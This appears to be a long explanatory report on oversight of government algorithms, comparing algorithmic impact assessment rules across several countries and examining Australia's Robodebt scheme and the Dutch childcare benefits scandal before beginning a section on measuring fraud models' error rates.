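| Assessment | Trigger | Who completes it | Who reviews it | Published? | Can the reviewer refuse? | Penalty for skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | System makes or supports decisions about people's rights or interests | Department running the programme | Peer reviewer chosen by the department, from Level II | Yes | No | No set fine; Treasury Board may act |
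| United States: M-25-21 | Agency rates the system high-impact | Deploying agency | Internal reviewer who did not develop the system | Only some answers, in the inventory | No | No fine; agency must stop using the system |
| EU: Article 27, from December 2027 | Public-service use of most high-risk AI | Deployer | Nobody has to; authority receives a notice | Summary only; none for police or migration | No approval step | Each member state decides |
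| Netherlands: IAMA | Algorithm may affect fundamental rights; mostly voluntary | Organisation that wants the algorithm, with a mixed group | No required outside reviewer | Not required | No | None |
| Britain: data protection | Likely high risk from using personal data | Organisation using the data | Data protection officer; regulator if high risk remains | Not required | Officer cannot; regulator can | Regulator may fine |
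| Britain: equality duty | Any public function | Public authority | A court, if someone sues | Varies by nation | Court can overturn the decision | No fine |
| Australia: federal AI policy | AI use meets the policy's criteria | Deploying agency | Approving official in the agency | Not required | Approving official can | None in the policy |

In every row of the table, the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment. The designs differ on publication and outside review, but none combines full publication with an outside reviewer who must examine every risky system and can block it. Canada publishes the most. Only Britain gives outsiders a veto, but one can act only after the agency acknowledges that a high risk remains, and the other only after someone sues.

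The table describes rules, but agencies might not follow them. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active AI framework.

### Why the assessor's incentives matter

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the American legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) gives a reason to expect problems with impact assessments however the form is designed. He separates two goals. An assessment should make developers consider harm while they can still change the design, and it should leave a record of their choices that regulators and policymakers can use later.

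Both goals depend on information that only the people building the system have. A regulator can demand an answer about training data but can't easily tell what the team left out. Developers therefore keep considerable discretion, and the rule works only if they cooperate willingly. Selbst argues that companies will use this discretion according to their ordinary incentives, including profit and fear of liability. For example, a company lawyer might advise engineers not to write down a possible harm in case the note ends up in court. This makes early changes to the design hard to secure, so the record is the more realistic goal.

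He suggests that governments keep assessments but fit the paperwork to the way companies already work, for example by asking for information at the points where a project pauses anyway.

Selbst writes about private firms, so the argument needs some adjustment for public agencies. A benefits office earns no profit from a fraud model, but it may have promised savings, and it can also worry about what a court or a journalist will read. Because it bought the model, it often lacks the knowledge that gives Selbst's companies their discretion. Article 27 requires the office to take the supplier's information into account when it describes risks. A supplier could truthfully report high overall accuracy, and an office that copied this into its assessment would miss the honest claimants whom the model flags. The supplier's commercial interests and the office's savings target would then both affect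 the assessment.

Governments have an advantage over the regulators Selbst describes because they can give orders to their own agencies. A ministry can require a supplier to hand over test results as a condition of the contract, and a cabinet can make every department publish. Canada's record on publication suggests that such orders work for Selbst's second goal. They do less for the first, since an order to consider harm seriously is hard to enforce.

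### Whether assessments change designs

One argument for early assessment is that problems are easier to fix before launch. Dropping postcodes from a model before training takes an afternoon. After launch, the office has to retrain and retest the model and explain the delayed savings to its minister. A well-meaning team may also have overlooked a problem, which a form or a meeting can bring to its attention without anyone having to resist an incentive. The Dutch trials support this second point, since participants said they valued hearing from people with other expertise.

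There is much less evidence that the assessments changed projects. The Canadian immigration department's work permit assessment may have led it to hide the newer study permit tool's rules from officers, but the department could also have learned to do this from running the older tools. In the United States, Veterans Affairs took a few high-impact systems out of use around the April 2026 deadline, but it had been told to switch off any that did not meet the requirements. This is therefore better evidence about assessments with a stopping rule than about assessments alone.

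Two better-known withdrawals appear to have had other causes. In 2020, after campaigners took it to court, the British Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality and promised data protection and equality assessments for the replacement. Amsterdam gave up a welfare fraud model after a live pilot showed bias, although the city had carefully assessed the model and tried to remove bias beforehand. That work may have made the city more willing to look for bias and to stop when the pilot revealed it.

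Some successful assessments probably never become public. Canadian departments publish only the version of the questionnaire that they complete just before launch, so a department that abandons a model because of the design-stage version publishes nothing. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of systems that went ahead, and readers can't tell from it how many were abandoned. Publishing the design-stage version as well, with a short note on what the department changed or dropped, would take little work and would help readers estimate that number.

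## Checking that the law allows the automation: Australia's Robodebt

Impact assessments deal mainly with how a system might affect people. Whether the agency has the legal power to run the system is a separate question, and Australian officials avoided answering it for more than four years. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government used tax records to claim debts from people who had received welfare benefits, and it calculated those debts in a way the law did not allow.

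The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, worked out who knew what and when.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only a total for a period that could be as long as the financial year. Like the debt calculator described earlier, Human Services' software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in that period, then compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

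Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in 26 weeks, then spends 26 weeks on benefit and correctly declares no earnings. If his employer reported the A$26,000 as earned over the whole year, averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 he spent on benefit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that his benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450, so the software would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The scheme's 10% "recovery fee" would bring the bill to A$6,435, although he owes nothing.

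If the employer had reported the right dates, the same formula would have assigned him A$2,000 for each fortnight he worked and found no debt. Averaging works when wages are steady and the reported dates are accurate, but for many people on benefits neither is true. An expert who advised the Royal Commission noted in Austaxpolicy that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging produced false debts for people who took that work.

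### Who had to prove what

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported that under the older process the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. They seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that it matched their real income.

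Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for records. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips about five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

If someone did not reply, the software averaged their income. It could also do this when people logged on and confirmed the annual total, which many did because the total was correct. The department did not warn them that it would use this answer to calculate a debt. It had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

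This was the legal fault as well as the practical one. A person owed a debt only if they had actually earned too much in a particular fortnight, and their failure to answer a letter was not evidence that they had.

### Legal advice and the 2015 budget

In June 2014, Human Services staff wrote that legislation was not a barrier to the plan. They relied on a section of the law that allows averaging only in narrow circumstances. In November, Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, a Social Services policy official wrote that month that the method "does not accord with legislation". The law journal LSJ reports that there is no evidence the legal advice reached Human Services at the time.

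The substance of the objections reached Human Services in January 2015. A summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes what happened next. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, sent the objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then redrafted the brief for ministers without the words "averaging" and "smoothing". The final version told Scott Morrison, the social services minister, that the plan needed a change in the law, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

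Eleven days later, the warning was gone from the draft budget proposal, which did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. The version that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March also said that the department would not change how it assessed income. The committee approved it.

The budget checklist included the question "Is legislation required?" This could mean legislation to authorise the spending or to make the scheme lawful. Some people involved took a "no" to mean that lawyers had checked the scheme, although the only lawyers who had looked at averaging had advised against it.

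The officials had a strong reason not to reopen the question of whether averaging was lawful. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. Parliament could have made averaging lawful only by retrospectively changing people's entitlements from years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. The scheme began on 1 July 2015, but Human Services obtained no legal advice of its own on averaging until January 2017.

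### What the departments told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and makes recommendations, but cannot order them to change. After a surge of complaints, the office opened an investigation in January 2017 whose scope included whether the scheme complied with the law.

Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion. She wrote that the government could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient failed to provide information, but cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. Social Services sent the Ombudsman the new opinion but withheld the 2014 advice.

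The Ombudsman's staff learned of the earlier concerns because Human Services had separately given them the February 2015 brief, which mentioned a change in the law. When they asked about it, Social Services also gave them the 2014 advice. Social Services said the old concerns no longer applied because Human Services had since adjusted the process to let people correct the figures. This was false, because the plan had always included that step.

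The Ombudsman's office drafted text about the scheme's legality but left it out of the final report. In that report, Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This is almost circular, since a department that knows only someone's annual income can hardly do better than average it. The report did recommend useful improvements to the letters, the fee and the help for vulnerable people.

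Ministers then used the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

The departments' deception explains much, but not all, of this failure. By March 2017, the Ombudsman had two legal opinions that plainly conflicted. The office could have compelled the departments to hand over more documents, paid for its own legal advice or sent the question to a tribunal. Glenn later conceded he should have gone to the tribunal, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023).

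Something similar happened two years later, when the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, objected to the section on legality in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's draft follow-up report. She wrote on 8 March 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain", and within five days the Ombudsman had agreed to remove the section. On 27 March, the government's own lawyers gave Leon draft advice that undermined her statement. She did not correct the statement, and the Ombudsman published the report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, without the section.

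### Warnings from lawyers and the tribunal

Meanwhile, people outside the programme kept finding the same legal fault.

| Date | Who found the fault | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, in a ruling on one debt | Did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, in a conference paper | Human Services' chief lawyer sent its head a summary, but nobody sought outside advice |
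| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in draft advice to Social Services | Paid the bill and never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central law office, in draft advice on a court case | Decided to ask the Solicitor-General, then took five months to send the request |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer | Told the responsible minister five weeks later, and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

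Carney's ruling was one of several against averaging. Human Services' lawyers reviewed it and found no legal error that would justify an appeal. The department fixed the debts of the people who won and otherwise ignored the rulings. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients, and even other tribunal members, might not know about them. In 2018, a department lawyer noted that appealing one of these decisions would bring the legal question into public view and undermine the scheme's "whole approach". Social Services dropped that appeal.

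The departments tried the same approach in court. When a recipient named Masterton sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato sued in June, but the Solicitor-General's opinion left the government without a proper defence, and it settled. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed.

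On 19 November 2019, shortly before the Amato settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### The cost, and who answered for it

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion but saved an estimated A$406 million, and it spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up. Robodebt therefore lost about A$565 million, not counting any harm to the people the government pursued.

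Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Recipients also brought a class action. The government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million including legal costs, on top of the refunds. The claimants later reopened the case using evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

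Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included Leon and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services when the scheme began. Neither could be punished under the code, because both had left the public service and the law allowed penalties only for current public servants.

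The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent former judge reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the budget proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators could not be used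 in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission had been harsher on Morrison, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption inquiry attributed his failure to notice the problem to shortcomings in the departments. These findings are compatible, since a minister can be careless without being corrupt. But his department knew about the legal problem and he presented the proposal to Cabinet, so it is hard to see who had a better opportunity to ask.

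### New rules and another unlawful system

The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place.

Progress on regulating automation has been slower. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider one consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to challenge them and published rules that experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026 in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

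By then, Australia had found another legal fault in a welfare system. The government can cancel a job seeker's benefit for failing to meet requirements such as looking for work. A 2022 law change gave officials discretion to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling, but the automated process kept cancelling benefits without that step. In 2025, the Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

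This case is much smaller than Robodebt, and the Ombudsman was far more direct about the law. Unlike in Robodebt, the law changed while the software stayed the same, so a legal check before launch would not have caught the problem unless someone repeated it when the law changed.

### Who should confirm that a system is lawful?

The Royal Commission recommended that Cabinet see more of the legal advice. Every new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, apart from any law authorising the money. Departments should attach any legal advice on that point and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed it and agrees. They should also finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

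This would have made the 2015 proposal much harder to pass. But Social Services' lawyers already worked outside the programme, and they put their doubts in writing before launch. Human Services went ahead because nothing required it to obtain a favourable opinion first. A useful rule therefore has to prohibit launch without written confirmation that the system is lawful, so that silence, a draft opinion or an unresolved objection would stop it.

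A lawyer who does not answer to either the programme or the head of its department should confirm that the law allows the automation. The Royal Commission found that in-house lawyers in both departments had lost their independence. The Australian Government Solicitor is still part of the government, but it had no savings target to meet and reached the right answer in 2019.

The lawyer also needs to see the actual calculation, because anyone who read only the 2015 budget proposal, which said that nothing would change, could have approved it in good faith. The lawyer's confirmation should name the section of the law that permits each step, including what happens when a person doesn't reply. The 2017 opinion named no such section, so it would not have met this requirement.

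Outside legal advice need not take long. The Australian Government Solicitor produced its draft within three weeks of the decision to ask for it, and Clayton Utz took about five weeks, while the scheme used averaging for more than four years. However, the recommended rules apply to proposals for Cabinet's budget process, so a department that automates something within its existing budget might never have to follow them.

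### Would an impact assessment have caught it?

An assessment form alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Australia's current AI assessment may not cover simple formulas such as Robodebt's. Even a form that did would have depended on answers from Human Services, whose officials had already told Cabinet that no legislation was needed and could have given the same answer on the form.

An assessment would have been more likely to reveal the practical harm. In 2014, the department's analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated manually. In its 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond, so averaging would clearly affect far more people than a "last resort" should. But the department already had these results and did not act on them. Staff drafted a brief on the pilots for Campbell, but according to an email, Withnell decided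 it would not go to her.

Australia's privacy regulator carried out three assessments of the data matching behind the scheme. They covered only narrow questions, and the regulator could not compel the department to produce documents for them. The Royal Commission judged the assessments "of little real consequence".

Publishing an assessment might have made more difference than just completing one. The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Carney ruled against averaging in March 2017, and Hanks published his criticism in July. If the department had published a plain description of the formula in 2015, lawyers outside government could have raised the same objections before most of the letters went out.

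## Choosing whom to investigate: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt calculated debts with a fixed formula, whereas the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which parents to check. The rules let the authority reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake. Its benefits service, Toeslagen, ran the model, investigated the parents, collected the debts and ruled on objections.

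The algorithm that people often blame for the scandal did discriminate, but the service also picked out families in other ways, and the software did not set the size of the debts.

### The benefit and the all-or-nothing rule

Since 2005, the Dutch government has covered part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the poorest families could get back up to 96% of their costs and high earners 33.3%. The government pays monthly advances and calculates the exact entitlement later, so an honest parent may owe money at the end of the year. The payments are still always advances, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament.

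Suppose a mother's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The service advances her €19,200, or 96%, and she should pay the other €800 herself, but she can document only €600 of that. A proportionate rule would give her 96% of the €19,800 she can show was spent, or €19,008, and she would have to repay €192.

For years, the service read the law to mean that a parent who hadn't paid her full share was entitled to nothing, so this mother would owe €19,200. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the strict reading until October 2019. The rule hit poor families hardest because they had received the largest advances. A high earner with the same childcare bill would have owed about €6,700.

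A second rule made large debts harder to repay. If the service had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed by default that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, officials used the threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. In the example, the strict reading alone turns a €192 correction into a debt far above the threshold.

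### Why the service went looking for fraud

Dutch governments had been tightening benefit enforcement since the 1980s, and from 2011 they concentrated on childcare benefit. In April 2013, a television report showed Bulgarians travelling to the Netherlands to claim benefits they weren't entitled to, and members of parliament demanded a crackdown. That year, the National Ombudsman said there was less social security fraud than the government claimed.

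The tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud, and the benefits service adopted its risk model in the same year. These efforts had to cover their costs with money recovered from suspected fraudsters. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, even if the accusation was wrong. A parent with a missing receipt was probably easier to find than a real fraudster, and under the all-or-nothing rule the government could recover as much money from her.

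### How the risk model selected parents

The service called its system the risk classification model. Developers trained it on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It also had what Amnesty International calls self-learning elements, which changed how it worked over time without a programmer writing each change.

The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, which is different from the risk of fraud. People who struggle with forms, change jobs often or speak little Dutch may make more mistakes without intending to cheat. If staff had been biased in choosing whom to check, the model could also have learned that bias.

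Each month, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and the service sent those with the highest scores to its staff. One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores, which Amnesty International considers racial profiling. The Dutch newspaper Trouw later reported that a low income also raised the score.

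The service suspended payments to the parents it selected before anyone had established that something was wrong. An official then checked each file by hand but could not see which information had produced the score, and so could not tell whether it was raised by an unusual number of childcare hours or by a foreign passport.

This check was also a weak safeguard because staff were looking for errors in the file, and under the strict rule almost any error justified taking back the whole benefit. A careful official could therefore uphold the model's flag without finding any fraud. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer, so they couldn't correct it.

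The service stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018 and deleted the indicator in April 2019. This may not have ended the unequal treatment, because other indicators can stand in for nationality.

### Separating the model from the other causes

The investigation that first exposed the scandal started with the fraud team's suspicions about certain childminding agencies, not with the model. The team investigated each agency's parents as a group. In 2014, for example, the service stopped the benefits of families who used the same agency in Eindhoven. The 2020 parliamentary report describes an assumption that about 80% of the parents in such groups were committing fraud.

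For some group investigations, staff received a spreadsheet of the parents and looked at their home towns, claimed hours, family ties and nationalities. In 2013, they kept no structured record of what they found. In two cases, the service responded to a tip about fraud by requesting the data of every applicant of a particular nationality.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, until early 2020. Some parents from the benefits scandal were on it, but it covered far more than benefits (DutchNews, 2022). WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the list had no proper legal basis and often contained wrong details, and that an internal investigation found managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk.

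| Cause | Whom it affected | What it did to them |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | Parents with a gap in their payments or paperwork | Turned small errors into debts for the whole benefit |
| Risk model | Parents with high monthly scores | Led to suspended payments and a manual check |
| Group investigations | Parents who used a suspected agency | Led to stopped benefits, often with no individual assessment |
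| Blacklist | Anyone whom tax staff had recorded as suspicious, including ordinary taxpayers | Marked them as possible fraudsters |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | Parents with debts above a threshold | Took away the right to pay in instalments |

These causes could combine. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the risk model, so an unproven suspicion about their tax return could lead to a check on their childcare benefit.

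In its section on method, Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. The report's summary is less careful. It describes the model and the pressure to recover money, then says the scandal followed "as a result". The narrower claim fits the dates better, since some families were affected before 2013, when the model did not exist.

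A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but parents with small errors would still have had to repay their entire benefit. If the service had reclaimed only what parents owed, far fewer would have been ruined, though a biased model would still have singled out foreign parents and interrupted their payments. The recovery rule therefore seems to have caused more of the financial damage, and the model more of the discrimination.

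### Who raised the alarm

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits service, wrote an internal memo concluding that the service had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of compensating the victims.

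The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 in *No Power Play but Fair Play*, a report on 232 of the families. He found their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. Dutch ombudsmen cannot issue binding orders, and the first payments came more than two years later. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the ombudsman's office, also warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious debt.

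The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept contesting the decisions and passed what she found to others. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned the finance ministry and often received incomplete answers. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the case to wide public attention from September 2018. The responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

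By then, an advisory committee had described the service's conduct as "institutional bias". The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, traces the term to the committee's report of November 2019. Here it meant that officials presumed parents guilty from the start, not that they discriminated by race. Other bodies later made findings of racial discrimination.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. *Blind to People and the Law*, the February 2024 report of a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, found that government, parliament and judges had all failed to protect people and warned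 that it could happen again.

### Two fines from the data protection authority

The only outside body to punish the tax authority was the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator. Its investigation began with a tip that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received in April 2017 about the use of dual nationality. In July 2020 it published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which identified three violations:

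1. The service had kept data on people's second nationality that it no longer needed.
2. It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
3. It had used nationality when investigating organised fraud.

News reports often blended these. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that inspectors should not have used second nationality to decide whom to investigate. The government disputed this in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. It accepted that caseworkers could see a second nationality on their screens, but denied that they used it to select people and said the regulator had not found that they did.

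The denial is compatible with the regulator's findings but is very narrow. According to Amnesty International, the model's indicator recorded only whether someone was Dutch, so a Dutch citizen with a second passport should have counted as Dutch. The service still gave foreign nationals higher scores and searched for applicants by nationality in fraud cases, and the regulator considered both practices discriminatory.

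In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over these violations. In April 2022 it fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over the blacklist, which broke privacy law in six ways. Unlike the ombudsman and Palmen, the regulator could impose fines, but the first came more than four and a half years after the tip, long after the service had removed nationality from the model. The investigation may have prompted that change. The two fines were a weak punishment, because taxpayers paid them and the ministry has since spent more than a thousand times as much on repairing the damage.

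### One service at every stage

The benefits service handled a parent's case from start to finish. It selected her file, suspended her payments, investigated her, set the debt and decided whether she could repay it in instalments. If she objected, the same service considered her objection, because under Dutch administrative law objections went to the body that had made the decision.

Objection procedures of this kind are normal in the Netherlands and often work well for simple mistakes. In this case, however, each successful objection reduced the recovered money that had to pay for the fraud drive. Many successful objections would also have shown that the group investigations or the model was unreliable, but the only people who could have noticed worked for the service that relied on them.

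Parents could appeal to a court, but this protected them less than it should have. The parliamentary committee found that the service had withheld relevant documents from case files, and judges applied the strict reading of the law even when the result was plainly harsh. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long. An independent court could protect parents only if its judges had the full file and were willing to question the rule.

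No one was required to examine the model itself. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using it, and that oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about how it worked, or even learn that it existed. An assessment would have had a good chance of catching the citizenship indicator, because someone would have had to document it and justify its use. It might well have missed the all-or-nothing rule, because that rule was not part of the software.

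### How many families were affected

By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who applied. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) gives these figures in the state secretary's answers to parliament. Earlier accounts often give a figure of about 26,000 parents.

The higher number counts people whom the government decided to compensate, and how many of them should have qualified is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people close to the process and saw internal emails and memos. According to them, at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)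 adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for others. Each parent received at least €30,000, so compensation for those 20,000 would total at least €600 million.

Much of the dispute is about old letters. The compensation office could recognise a parent if the service had stopped her benefit without assessing her case individually. The office sometimes concluded this because the service couldn't prove it had written to the parent first. Records of what the service sent do exist, and they might show that some of those parents received a letter and didn't reply.

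Palmen rejected NRC's account in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded, and that many parents qualified for several reasons. She said a reliable number would require repeating every assessment, which she refuses to do because the government promised parents certainty.

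Her reasons for leaving the parents alone are good, but they do not show that NRC's estimate is wrong. The compensation office also made errors in the other direction, because its quick first test rejected 14,805 parents whom it recognised as victims after a full assessment. These parents make up about a third of all recognised victims.

### Children placed in care

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that more than 2,000 children of recognised victims went into care between 2015 and 2022. That figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022, the office compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had generally made child protection measures more likely. Affected families were subject to these measures more often than the average family, but so were the similar families.

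An average over tens of thousands of parents can hide serious harm to a few. If the service's demands led to eviction or a breakdown in some families, the effect could disappear among the many who repaid smaller sums. It would be even harder to detect if some of the parents recognised as victims weren't victims. Someone has to read the file to find out what happened to a particular child.

That has mostly not happened. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all the care placements would not go ahead for now. About 300 of the children then petitioned parliament for one. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready for years to study the grounds for the placements.

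Children have had more success in court. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a judgment published on 25 November 2026 in which the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

### Compensation by the end of 2026

The government had spent about €6.9 billion on the compensation effort by the end of 2025 and had made €11.6 billion available in total. Just over €1.7 billion of the spending was basic compensation for parents. The effort also includes paying off families' debts, compensating them for further losses, giving them practical support and employing the staff to run it.

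About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000 after their full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The compensation office had finished almost all of these assessments by the end of 2025.

Parents who lost more, such as a home or a business, can claim further damages. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The ministry expects about 26,000 claims and aims to have compensated everyone by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the private foundation handling most of the claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. Four out of five parents choose the foundation, although the ministry's own online service can make an offer in a month, about three times as fast. Some may choose it because they want to tell their story to a person or don't want to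 deal with the ministry again.

The compensation process has kept some of the structure that failed these parents. The finance ministry's compensation office assesses their applications and also decides their objections to its decisions. An advisory committee reviews the objections first, but the state secretary appoints its members. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the office did not follow the committee's advice in 24 cases, to the parent's disadvantage. It doesn't record how often it departs from the advice to a parent's benefit.

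At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. By then, courts had ordered the office to decide by a certain date 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

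## Testing welfare fraud models for error and discrimination

Nobody outside the Dutch benefits service could say how often its childcare model wrongly flagged parents. The calculation is simple once someone has investigated enough claims to know which ones contain mistakes. The agency that runs a model usually has the records of those investigations. It also tends to choose what to calculate and decide whether a gap between groups is acceptable.

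### Counting a model's mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of the claims contain an error. A model flags 1,000 claims, and 100 of those contain an error.

| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three figures describe how well the model did:

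- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The share of errors found is 100 out of 200, or 50%.
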